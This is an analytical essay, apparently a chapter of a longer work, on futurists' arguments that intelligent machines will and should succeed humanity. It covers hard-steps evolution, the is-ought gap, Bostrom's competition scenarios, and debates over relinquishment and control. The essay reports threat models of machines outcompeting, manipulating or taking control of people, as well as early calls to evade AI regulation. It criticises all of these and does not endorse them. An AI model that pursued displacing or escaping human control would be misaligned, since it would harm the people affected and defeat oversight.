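### What one case can show

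The calculation does not show that the true chance is 63%, because it takes Mayr's single case at face value. The table compares three possible worlds, in which intelligent species arise independently of one another at different average rates:

| Average number of origins per planet | Planets with at least one | Share of those planets with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
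| 3 | 95% | 84% |

Humans' existence gives no reason to prefer one row to another, because they would find at least one origin in their planet's past whichever row is true. A second, independent origin would be much more informative, because it is common in the bottom row and very rare in the top one. The lack of a second civilization on Earth is only weak evidence for a low rate, because humans began looking as soon as the first one appeared, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years or so. A first intelligent species may also prevent a second by taking over the planet.

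### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to learn more from the single case of Earth by considering when humans appeared. The Earth was then about 4.6 billion years old, close to half the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, Carter reasoned, humans should have found themselves on a younger planet. It would be an odd coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts, since the two processes are unrelated. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, so it appears on only a few lucky planets.

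In Carter's model the delay comes from "hard steps", events so unlikely that most planets never get through them. On the few planets that complete all the steps in time, their dates are spread like random points over the habitable period. The average date of the last one is then

date of last step = habitable period × n ÷ (n + 1)

where n is the number of steps. One step would on average come halfway through the period, and the last of four steps would come 80% of the way through. Carter's figure for the Sun's lifetime suggested one step, or perhaps two. Later researchers estimated that the Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun dies. Humans then arrived about 80% of the way through, which suggests four.

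In 2025 Daniel Mills and three colleagues challenged this reasoning in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They proposed that humans appeared late because the Earth could not support them earlier, so intelligence could still be likely to evolve. People need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the planet's history.

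Mills and colleagues also questioned whether an event that seems to have happened once must be improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. For example, the ancestors of plants gained photosynthesis by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out early, no one would know about them. The first lineage to take a step may also fill the available space, or change the environment so much that no other can follow. Human intelligence might be such a case if modern humans helped to drive the Neanderthals to extinction.

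*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) defended a revised hard steps model that allows for environmental delays. Oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up after photosynthesis began to release it, and large animals evolved more than a billion years after complex cells did. If these delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to two or three. Watson's candidates were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, probably complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals.

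Watson has the stronger argument about human intelligence. He saw no basic reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Even by the estimates of Mills and colleagues, the air had enough oxygen for people throughout the age of the dinosaurs. Lack of oxygen therefore can't explain the delay over the last few hundred million years, though it may explain much of the delay before that.

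Astronomers may test the two views by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, many old, Earth-like planets should have plenty of oxygen. Watson expects almost none of them to have it. Because oxygen can also form without life, he recommends looking for methane too. The two gases react with each other, so if both are present, something must keep replacing them. Finding them together would show that photosynthesis is not a hard step. To learn whether intelligence is a hard step, astronomers would need to find signs of technology, or search enough suitable planets without finding any.

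### Birds, octopuses and separate origins

The evidence is better for complex thinking short of technology, because such thinking seems to have evolved more than once on Earth. Crows use tools and solve problems, yet the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, which lived about 320 million years ago, probably had a fairly simple brain. In 2025 researchers led by Fernando García-Moreno compared developing brains in chicks, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they sense, but the team found that the nerve cells in them form at different times and in different regions of the brain. This suggests that the two groups evolved the circuits separately, although they may have inherited some of the starting material from their common ancestor.

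Octopuses are an even clearer case. They also use tools, and Mills and colleagues write that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm with little intelligence. Mayr had doubted whether octopuses and their relatives should count.

Because intelligence of this kind arose two or three times, it is unlikely to depend on one extraordinary accident. These origins support Conway Morris's view that some abilities evolve repeatedly. They are weaker evidence about the step from a crow's tools to a radio telescope, which only one lineage is known to have taken. Mills and colleagues note that most of the abilities behind human technology, such as communication and the passing on of learned behaviour, exist in other animals to a lesser degree. The step may therefore be smaller than it looks, or it may depend on a rare combination of abilities that are each fairly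 common. Remains of an earlier technological species would settle the question, but Mills and colleagues doubt they would be easy to recognise after many millions of years.

### From brains to machines

Even if biologists found a driven trend toward larger brains in most groups of animals, it would not follow that machines will take over from them. Such a trend would arise because animals with slightly larger brains leave more offspring, and computers have no part in that process. It would be reasonable to expect more large-brained animals in the future, and perhaps more species capable of technology. Similarly, someone who had traced the improvement of flight in birds over 100 million years could have predicted better birds, but would have had no grounds for predicting aeroplanes.

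The lack of a general evolutionary trend towards complexity or intelligence would not be evidence against intelligent machines either. They would need only one species able to build them, just as aeroplanes did, regardless of how birds' wings were evolving.

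## Whether what evolves next is better

The futurists' fifth claim is that people should welcome machine succession. Even if evolution did run toward intelligence and machines were its next stage, this claim would still depend on whether what comes next is better.

### The futurists' reasons

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt asked Moravec about people who did not love progress. Moravec compared researchers like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder" and said that progress "is inflicted on people" just as natural evolution is. He said those people would get used to it and should enjoy it. Even if progress is as hard to stop as the boulder, that is no reason to enjoy it. Getting used to it doesn't make it good either, since most people get used to growing old without concluding that ageing is good.

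Moravec had other reasons for favoring succession, though. He called the robots "a continuation of us" and said they would not mean human extinction any more than a new generation of children does. He asked whether anyone wanted more millennia of "the same old human soap opera", and said his purpose was to push toward "expanded possibilities". He also thought that people who changed themselves radically could survive disasters, such as a large comet, that would otherwise kill them. Some readers were appalled. According to Platt, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

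Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, came closer to deriving a duty from evolution. He wrote that we owe our minds to the lives and deaths of every creature that took part in the struggle of evolution, and that our job is to keep all this work from ending in "meaningless waste". The word "work" suggests that those creatures were building toward something. But natural selection has no goal, so never building a successor would leave nothing unfinished.

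De Garis stated the duty most plainly, although he put it as a question. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he asked whether humanity had a "moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution", and whether failing to do so would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he declared himself a Cosmist and wrote that Cosmists would regard stopping at the human level as a "cosmic tragedy". He also supposed that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if humanity died out. If so, a failure to build artilects wouldn't matter to the universe either, and would be a tragedy only for those who value artilects, as he did.

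### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume identified the gap in such arguments around 1740, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is true of God or human affairs, then suddenly switch to statements about what ought to be. He thought the switch was easy to miss and that writers should explain how the second kind of statement follows from the first.

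The argument from evolution has the same gap until someone adds a second premise:

1. Intelligent machines will come after humans in evolution.
2. What comes later in evolution is better.
3. So intelligent machines will be better than humans.

Fossils and computer prices are evidence for the first premise at most, since measurements can show a trend but not progress.

Hume discussed a case of succession in which an oak drops a seed, and the sapling that grows from it eventually overtops and kills the oak. The sapling is related to the oak as a murderous child is to the murdered parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concluded that reason cannot discover wrongness just by examining how things are related. The example counts equally against anyone who finds merit in succession, since nobody praises the sapling either.

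Facts still matter to ethics if Hume is right. If suffering is bad, evidence that a machine causes suffering counts against building it. But such an argument needs a premise about what is good or bad, and a theory of how species change doesn't contain one.

### Fitter, more evolved and better

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian Huxley's grandfather and Darwin's best-known defender, addressed this question in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest" for much of the confusion, because "fittest" sounds like "best". Fitness depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red.

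Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral feelings had too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said. This answers de Garis's argument in *The Artilect War* that evolution gave people curiosity and a drive to go beyond their limits, which will push them to build artilects. Evolution presumably also gave people the fear that makes some of them Terrans, so they need another standard to decide which impulse to follow.

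Huxley went further than Hume and argued that society makes moral progress by "combating" the evolutionary process that produced us. Ferocity and cunning helped early humans defeat their competitors, but civilised people now punish many of the acts these traits lead to. In his view, morality aims to make as many people as possible fit to survive. By this standard, machines outcompeting and displacing people would be the kind of outcome morality is supposed to prevent.

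T. H. Huxley overstated the conflict between ethics and evolution, as he partly admitted in a note. Bees and wolves also restrain themselves for the good of a group, so ethics is itself a product of evolution, much as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. The American philosopher John Dewey developed this point in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898). He argued that human surroundings include laws, customs and ideals, so in a decent society the fittest people may well be the considerate ones. Dewey's reply is good, but it gives little support to anyone who trusts evolution to turn out well by itself, because it makes the result depend on the society people create.

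The English philosopher G. E. Moore examined Spencer's version in 1903, in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. Spencer had argued at length that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others. Moore objected that Spencer then wrote as though he had shown that they are better, when this was the step that most needed proof. Moore added that Spencer elsewhere held that conduct is good only if it leads to more pleasure than pain. On that view, evolution would be a guide to what is good if more evolved lives were always more pleasant.

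Spencer also held that more life is better as long as it is pleasant on balance. Moore replied that a small amount of very pleasant life can contain more pleasure than a large amount that is barely worth living. A thousand lives with 50 units of pleasure each contain 50,000 in total, while 10,000 lives with one unit each contain 10,000. So even if machine minds far outnumbered human ones and every one of them enjoyed its life, their world would not necessarily be happier.

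Moore thought that Spencer was influenced by a mistake Moore called the naturalistic fallacy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains, he held that goodness is a simple property that no one can analyse in non-moral terms. One sign of this is that a person can know that something is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Many later philosophers doubt that this proves so much, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and none of the futurists offered a comparable reason to think that being good just is being more evolved.

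Moore also denied that progress is a law of nature. He considered natural selection a law because it describes what will happen under given conditions. Under other conditions, the same law would lead to lower forms replacing higher ones, or to human extinction. He called the rise from lower to higher forms "a temporary historical process" that happened because conditions on Earth allowed it. Gould reached a similar conclusion from fossils more than 70 years later.

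### Midgley and the escalator

The British philosopher Mary Midgley thought that many scientists had turned evolution into a faith. In *Evolution as a Religion*, a shorter version of her 1985 book of the same name, Midgley (1987) compared their picture of evolution to an escalator that rises steadily from lifeless matter to humanity and on to higher things. She traced the picture to Lamarck and Spencer and pointed out that Darwin had distrusted it. Darwin's theory arranges species like the branches of a bush, with no main branch.

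Midgley's chief example was the molecular biologist William Day, who ended a serious book on the origin of life by predicting "Omega man". Day saw the human intellect as only a stage between the primates and this new species, which he thought might succeed humans in fewer than 10,000 years. Because ordinary evolution would be too slow, he concluded that "man will make him". Midgley was writing before *Mind Children* appeared, and her targets were mostly thinking of genetic engineering, but Day's reasoning is close to the futurists'. He observed that the great steps in evolution had come at ever shorter intervals, and inferred that another was due.

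Midgley thought "a duty to produce the inevitable" was an odd idea. If the next stage will arrive whatever people do, they need no duty to bring it about. If they have a choice, they need some reason to choose it besides its being next. De Garis avoided the first problem because he believed that people could refuse to build artilects, but he still needed such a reason for building them.

Midgley then asked why intelligence should take precedence over every other human ideal. People admire Einstein, Beethoven, the Buddha and Napoleon for different qualities, and a designer could not maximise all those qualities at once. Clever people can be as weak or as wicked as stupid ones, and cleverness makes the wicked ones more dangerous. People would therefore have to weigh a plan to build superior beings against other aims, such as lasting peace.

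Some of her objections have less force against machines. She said improving humans would be too slow to help with urgent problems because people take twenty years to grow up, but engineers can replace a computer program within months. She also thought it incoherent for the lesser to design the greater, and asked whether a fool could invent a genius. But the engineers who built AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, as their program did. They knew what they were trying to improve because Go has a clear winner, whereas nobody has a comparable rule for judging a successor to humanity.

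Midgley also discussed the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who worried about what evolutionary progress could mean to ordinary people. He decided that the forgotten multitudes had not lived in vain, provided that they too had "made the effort to climb". Midgley asked how anyone could complacently write this as the epitaph for nearly all of humanity. The same question applies to Minsky's remark about waste, which suggests that earlier lives need a successor to give them a point, although a life can be worth living for the person or animal that lives it, whatever comes after it. In *Science as Salvation* (1992), Midgley extended her criticism to scientists who expected intelligence to spread through the universe and outlast the stars, and who took this as a substitute for religious hope. De Garis openly held such a hope and called Cosmism a "scientific religion".

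### Value without evolution

The futurists can accept these objections and still defend welcoming machine succession. They can say that intelligence, knowledge or the continuation of human culture is good in itself, and that evolution only shows how more of it will come about. Moore allowed for this defense, agreeing that the theory of evolution may help people learn what they can achieve and how, even if they can't use it to determine which results are best.

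Much of what the futurists wrote fits this version better than the cruder one. Moravec complained about the human soap opera because he thought new kinds of experience were worth more than further repetition. De Garis valued knowledge and the awe he felt at the size of the universe. Minsky objected that traditional ethics values only individuals, and wanted it to consider cultures and sciences as well. These are serious views about what matters, and people held versions of them long before Darwin.

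This defence avoids the fallacy, but it depends on the premise about value, which evolution does not support. That premise must also justify replacing people, which is harder than justifying building the machines. Someone who thinks that knowledge is good in itself has a reason to build machines that discover things, but a world in which people and machines both flourish might contain just as much knowledge. To welcome machine succession, that person must also believe that the world would be better with machines in the leading place.

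One problem with the appeal to continuity is that a successor can inherit much of a culture without inheriting what made it worth having. An invader who learned everything from a conquered people and then killed them would also be continuing their culture. Parents are usually glad when their children outdo them because they expect the children to have good lives and to share some of what the parents care about. Moravec expected the robots to keep many human priorities, since their first programs would come from people. But he also told Platt that unsupervised machines would compete and evolve rapidly. Their priorities would then depend on what helped them compete, whatever their first programs contained.

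It also matters whether the machines would be conscious. If they felt nothing, no one would enjoy Moravec's expanded possibilities or de Garis's awe. Moravec thought a robot could act as if it were conscious and say that it was, and asked how anyone could prove otherwise. That may be a fair reply to someone certain that machines can't be conscious, but anyone who wants to hand the world to them needs some evidence that they are, and a robot programmed to say so provides very little. Minsky, who had a fuller answer, thought consciousness was not a single ingredient, and that a machine with enough different ways of thinking, able to switch when one failed, would seem conscious to anyone who watched it. If he was right that nothing more is needed, very capable machines would probably have experiences, though these might not be pleasant.

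### What competition preserves

In their revised argument, the futurists also assume that evolution will produce more of whatever they value. Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, which people may or may not value. In his essay, Minsky gave the example of a kind of octopus that stops eating after spawning and starves to death. If someone removes one of its glands, it eats again and lives twice as long. Selection rarely favours genes that lengthen life beyond what the young require. Minsky concluded that people should use technology to live far longer, so he was willing to reject the results of selection when he disliked them.

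Parasites such as the barnacle *Sacculina* show how much of an animal's body can disappear through evolution. In another note to his lecture, Huxley mentioned *Lernaea*, a worm-like parasite of fish that has no limbs, although its relatives are active animals with many limbs. Tapeworms have no mouth or gut because they live in the intestines of animals that digest their food for them.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a similar loss among minds. He gave the name "Panglossian view" to the belief that evolution's past record is a good reason to expect desirable results in the future. He granted for the sake of argument that complexity and intelligence would keep increasing, and described two ways in which everything people value could still vanish.

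In the first, digital minds buy abilities from specialists. A mind that can hire a language module no longer needs its own command of language, and one that can hire a planner no longer needs to make its own decisions. Minds that do everything themselves may enjoy it, but they produce less and gradually lose out. Eventually there might be a rich and brilliant society whose parts feel nothing, so nobody in it would benefit. Bostrom objected to machines that feel nothing replacing biological humans, but not to machines replacing them as such, since he saw no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon.

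In the second, the minds remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. People enjoy music, jokes, friendship and sport because the inclination toward them once helped their ancestors, or at least did them no harm. These activities might not help in a future economy. Suppose that a million machines fill all the available computers. Half of them spend a tenth of their time on music, and the rest work all the time. After each round, new copies of each kind replace them in proportion to the work that kind did. Even if no machine dislikes music, the musical machines fall below 1% of the total after 44 rounds, and after 132 rounds, on average, fewer than one remains.

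If the number of places can grow, the musical machines might survive as a shrinking share of a larger population. Bostrom thought this would also be a disaster, because the other machines would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

He also considered the argument that the winners would deserve the world because they were fitter. He answered that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call their victory good. De Garis had come close to this point in 1989, when he asked how an artilect could judge a change to its own highest goals without a higher standard. He wrote that quality in biology means being better able to survive, and that artilects might have no other test. If so, the next phase of evolution would be better in the same sense as the germs in the plague example, by being better at surviving.

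Bostrom, who proposed worldwide coordination as a remedy, did not predict either outcome. Roughly human-like minds might be the most efficient, in which case competition would preserve them, but he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this. His examples are enough to refute the claim that competition reliably produces good results.

Bostrom's best hope for play and art under free competition was that they might serve as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and a good joke shows a quick mind. He gave three reasons for doubt. Many displays evolved to attract mates, and machines may reproduce without them. Others might also inspect a machine's abilities directly, just as a bank asks for financial records and ignores a customer's expensive watch. And some displays are wasteful, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest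 competed by destroying their own wealth. In the example of the million machines, musical ability would have to raise a machine's output per hour by more than 11% to make up for the time spent on music.

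## Whether calling it inevitable discouraged steering

Bostrom warned that competition could destroy much of what people value, which gives people a reason to steer machine succession. But they will try only if they think steering might work, and critics of the futurists suspected that calling succession inevitable persuaded people not to try.

### How the claim could discourage effort

What an effort is worth depends on how far it changes the odds and how much is at stake:

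value of effort = change in the chance of success × value of success

Suppose that a good outcome is worth 1,000,000 units and that a campaign for a safety law would raise its chance by a tenth of a percentage point. The campaign is then worth 1,000 units, so it makes sense if it uses 100 units of resources. Someone who believes that the outcome will be the same whatever people do puts the increase at zero, so to them the campaign is worth nothing, however much is at stake.

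Few people are that certain. A person who is 80% sure that nothing can make a difference should still value the campaign at 200 units, twice its cost. Only someone more than 90% sure should give up.

Expectations about other people can do more damage. Suppose a law needs 51 votes out of 100, and each legislator will support it only if it looks likely to pass, because nobody wants to be blamed for a lost cause. If they all expect the same outcome, that outcome happens. A respected forecaster who announces that no such law can pass might then cause it to fail, even if every legislator wanted it.

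### Whether, when, in what form and under whose control

People may still be able to influence an event that is inevitable. Every person will die, but doctors can often postpone death and make it less painful. Likewise, even if machine succession is certain to happen, that does not settle when it will happen, what form it will take, or who will control it.

Even if machine succession were inevitable, its timing, its form and who controlled it could still matter a great deal. A delay of thirty years would give researchers time to learn how to build safer machines. Humans could gradually merge with machines, or machines could look after humans, or machines could feel nothing and have no use for anyone. Control could lie with voters, a single company, an army or nobody.

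Being certain about the first question, whether succession will happen, should even make work on its form more attractive. That work is useful only if succession happens, so it is worth twice as much to someone who thinks succession is certain as to someone who gives it a 50% chance. The inevitability claim therefore discourages all effort only if people also apply it to the other three questions.

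### Joy's proposal and the replies

Reading Kurzweil and Moravec alarmed Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, and that the products might copy themselves out of control. He called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He wrote that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but he did not think it was too late to change course.

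In the essay, Joy also gives a rare first-hand report of the inevitability claim weakening his own effort. In the 1980s he had read *Engines of Creation*, in which Eric Drexler described a future of plenty built by nanotechnology. The book gave him "a sense of calm". He thought such progress was perhaps inevitable, so he saw less need to stay up all night solving problems in the present. But he was relaxing about a pleasant future, and he did not say that he had given up trying to prevent harm. In 1989 he told a conference that scientists must worry about the ethics of nanotechnology. He later dropped the subject because physicists convinced him that the technology might not work, at least not soon, and he turned to writing software for the internet.

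On 1 April 2000 Joy defended his proposal at Stanford University, at a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, organised it, and Kurzweil, Moravec and Kelly were also on the panel. Moravec agreed with Joy that the new technologies need no special materials and can be developed on a small scale, but concluded from this that the possibility of stopping them was "essentially zero". He added that competition rewards any company that slightly improves even one process.

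Moravec expected society to develop defences after an attack, much as animals evolved immune systems after the first parasites appeared. He thought an engineered disease might do considerable damage, but that the world would then put a thousand times as many people to work against it as had created it. This plan discourages precautions because it leaves the main effort until after the harm. It can work against a disease that spares most people, but not against a machine that has already taken control, since nobody could then organise the response.

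*Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a report in The Integrity Papers by one of the 700 to 800 people in the audience, describes Kurzweil reading out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware because it might do harm. Everyone laughed except Joy. Within half an hour, Kurzweil conceded that pressing ahead with everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise.

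Kurzweil (2000) gave a fuller answer that October in *Promise and Peril*. He called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable result" of a trend toward smaller parts that runs through all technology. He argued that no one could abandon it as a field, because many separate projects were pursuing it for different purposes. He also argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide", and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

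But Kurzweil also supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. He also wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he even saw a valuable role for a "constructive Luddite movement". So for Kurzweil, the inevitability claim ruled out banning a whole field but not regulating work within it.

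*Wired* printed 85 responses to Joy in July. In the mailing-list post *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), an opponent of Joy's reports with disappointment that most were favourable. Even Vinge called the question of how finely to relinquish technology "a nice way to think about all this". He warned against bans that can be enforced only with the banned technology, as when the police would need molecular machines to find illegal ones. The magazine's readers had probably heard more talk of unstoppable technology than almost anyone, so their response is evidence against the idea that such talk had made them fatalists. But the evidence is weak, because editors chose the letters and praising a warning takes little effort.

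*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* went further than Kurzweil, calling relinquishment a "utopian fantasy". It argued that if the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and fairly easy to detect, it could hardly stop every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies. The comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, because although nine countries now have nuclear weapons, many more could have built them.

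No government adopted Joy's proposal. In 2003 the US Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. The same law ordered a study of how to develop the field responsibly, covering self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in artificial intelligence. This approach was much closer to Kurzweil's position than to Joy's, though it doesn't show that legislators thought the technology was unstoppable, since they may simply have wanted its benefits.

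### Lanier and the self-fulfilling prophecy

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, accused the futurists most directly. In his essay "One Half a Manifesto", which Leitl (2000) copied to a mailing list in *Lanier's losing his edge?*, he attacked a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". They included the ideas that Darwin's theory, or something like it, explains all creativity and culture, and that computers would soon become masters of life and matter. Lanier compared this creed to some of history's worst ideologies because it included a belief in "historical predestination".

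Lanier expected large and sudden changes too, but thought that whatever happened would be the responsibility of "individual people who do specific things". He called treating technology as if it were autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". His best example was that Americans borrowed money they did not need because simple programs would then give them better credit ratings. People had given the programs power by changing their own behaviour to suit them, even though the programs had not become clever enough to run people's finances.

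The example shows how people can hand over decisions without noticing, but it doesn't show that the futurists' books caused this. Borrowers wanted cheap loans, and most had probably never heard of Moravec.

Lanier also did not use his argument to call for controls on intelligent machines, because he thought that programmers could not write software good enough to create them. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots, and decided to worry more about human culture than about the machines. His conclusion was reasonable given his premise, but AI systems have since learned to write a great deal of working software.

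John Seely Brown of Xerox and the researcher Paul Duguid turned the charge of fatalism against Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They argued that his talk of missing brakes could be "unintentionally disarming" society by making it feel that nothing could help. They thought that both enthusiasts and pessimists looked only at the technology and so overlooked the courts, protesters, regulators and customers who shape it. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer had predicted that uranium would heat homes and power cars, and as late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, when it actually had about 100.

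Their other main example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years European regulators had blocked it, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies and some American farmers had uprooted their crops. One supporter declared food biotechnology dead, but farmers now grow modified crops on about 200 million hectares, more than four times the area in 2000. The European Union still grows very little. Opposition strongly affected where and how fast the technology spread, but did not stop it.

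### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing is the clearest case of someone refusing to steer the form of machine succession because he thought steering was impossible. In September 1998, when he was 18, he wrote in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?" He thought that what happened inside the Singularity would depend very little on how people started it, and that any influence the starting conditions did have could last only by shielding the machine from the truth. He expected attempts at control to end in disaster. That December, he wrote that what mattered was for the intelligence to exist, and that "after that, I've handed over the responsibility".

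Yudkowsky (1999) thought people could influence when the Singularity came. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he said he was describing how to change the future, not how to predict it. He wanted programmers to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before a war fought with nanotechnology could kill everyone. He told supporters to oppose regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. He thought certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

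Yudkowsky believed that people could affect whether and when the Singularity came but not what followed, so he worked to bring it about sooner and left the rest to the machine. Kurzweil expected it to come on schedule and wanted to influence its form.

Over the next few years he dropped the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would do the right thing without help. By 2001 he was writing about how to design an AI with friendly goals. In a 2023 article in *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

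When he came to believe people could influence a machine's goals, he began trying to do so, as the formula would predict. But he had also come to expect a much worse result if nobody tried, and that alone would have made trying more worthwhile.

Claims about the future can also move people to act. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled that when he read Vinge's description of the Singularity, he thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

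### Futurists who planned for control

Moravec proposed more detailed controls than almost anyone, though the claim that machine succession was inevitable should have discouraged him more than any other futurist. At the end of *Mind Children*, he noted that people, unlike natural selection, can accept losses now for larger gains later. He wanted them to use this ability to nudge evolution toward "further improved vision", meaning minds that could see farther ahead than ours, so the steering he urged was toward machine succession.

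In 1993 Moravec described how human voters might keep control of companies run entirely by robots. He saw no reason to give machines the vote. A company's mind would have powerful modules to make plans, but much simpler ones would set its goals. People could write all of corporate law into those simpler modules, with weights to settle conflicts between rules. A company built this way would not want to cheat, though people would have to adjust the rules when it found creative ways to interpret them.

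He added safeguards in case that failed. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw company, by refusing to serve it or even by using force. Anti-trust rules would split any company that grew too large. Humans who wanted to become powerful robots would have to give up their legal standing as humans and leave the Earth, with a payment large enough to set up a home in space.

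The plan relies on voters to control the companies, but Moravec also wrote that the companies would study human psychology in detail and manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers" to sell their products. He did not conclude that this weakened the plan, but companies that can steer their customers could probably also persuade them to relax the rules, even without breaking any.

Moravec did not expect human control to last forever. In a passage of *Robot* that Joy quoted, he compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which disappeared within a few thousand years after better competitors arrived from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would raise the price of land and energy beyond what humans could afford. Taxes and laws could prevent that, "perhaps for a long while". He was close to a fatalist about whether succession would happen,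 but he thought people could greatly influence when and how it happened.

Drexler combined the same two attitudes. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he objected to a ban by one country for the same reason as Vinge. He concluded that people should prepare, and started the Foresight Institute for that purpose. The institute modeled its guidelines on the US National Institutes of Health's safety rules for genetic engineering. Kurzweil supported an idea called the "broadcast architecture", in which molecular machines would not store the instructions for copying themselves. Each machine would have to get them from a secure central computer, so the computer's operators could halt all copying by ending the transmission.

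Joy thought some of Drexler's safeguards were naive. Nobody could test the guidelines on the danger they were written for, because no one has built the general-purpose molecular machines that Joy expected within twenty years. But the guidelines do show that people who believed a technology was coming could spend years trying to make it safer.

Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a "singleton" could direct evolution in the long run. By this he meant a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, able to prevent its members from undermining it. It might be a democratic world government, a dominant machine or a shared moral code with effective enforcement. A singleton could change which minds do best, for instance by subsidising the musical machines in the earlier example. But it could also make a mistake that nobody else could correct.

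### Other reasons for doing nothing

Many people who rejected Joy's proposal did not think the technology was inevitable. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that Raj Reddy, who founded the robotics institute where Moravec worked, said none of Joy's, Kurzweil's or Moravec's predictions would come true. Reddy did not believe that society would spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. At the Stanford symposium, Kelly answered "no way" to the question in the event's title, because he expected machines to fill many specialised roles without fully replacing people. Brown and Duguid cite a robotics conference in 2000 where experts were asked to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans, and collectively answered zero.

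Disbelief in machine succession lowers the value of trying to steer it, as fatalism does. In the campaign example, a person who gives machine succession a 1% chance of being possible should value the campaign at 10 units, below its cost of 100. A person who thinks succession is possible but is 80% sure that nobody can affect it should value the campaign at 200. If the experts at that conference were typical, disbelief would have discouraged far more people than the inevitability claim did.

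Some critics thought no one could choose wisely which technologies to give up. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos pointed out that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society, and asked how they could make such judgments in advance. This is a real difficulty for Joy, but people can make rules for a technology without judging it as a whole, as governments do when they require seat belts in cars.

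The dangers also seemed far off, which weakened the case for acting. Moravec predicted human-class robots in the 2030s. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year gives a harm thirty years away 23% of the weight of the same harm today, and politicians who face an election in four years may discount it much more. A law would also have had little to regulate in 2000, since no AI system was close to escaping anyone's control. Companies expected large profits, and as Joy observed, nobody made money by publicising the dangers.

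It is hard to tell afterwards whether people declined to steer the technology because they thought it was inevitable or because they wanted it. Kurzweil and Moravec called it unstoppable, but they also looked forward to it, and would probably have opposed a broad ban even if they had thought one would work. Some people may call a result inevitable because they want it and would like others to stop objecting. The claim would then be an excuse for inaction and not its cause. Measuring the claim's effect would have required comparing people who heard it with similar people who did not, and nobody seems to have done this with the readers of the 1990s.

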